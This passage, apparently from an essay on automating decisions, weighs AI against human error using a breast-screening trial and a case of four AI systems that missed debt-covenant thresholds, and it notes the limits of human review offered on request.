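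This reply is persuasive for breast screening because the trial compared the two systems directly. The improvement was also consistent across ages and levels of breast density, so it didn't come at the expense of one of those groups. An office can't make the same argument if it has never measured its own staff's error rate, or if the error rate for some of its clients is much higher than the average.

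Automatic acceptance can also spread one mistake much further than a careless employee would. The four AI systems that overlooked debt-covenant thresholds all followed the same faulty rule and would have applied it to every filing they received.

Organizations can let people ask for a human review, which helps those who can recognize an error, such as someone whose insurance claim was wrongly refused. It doesn't help a woman whose screening result wrongly came back clear, because she has no reason to ask for one.
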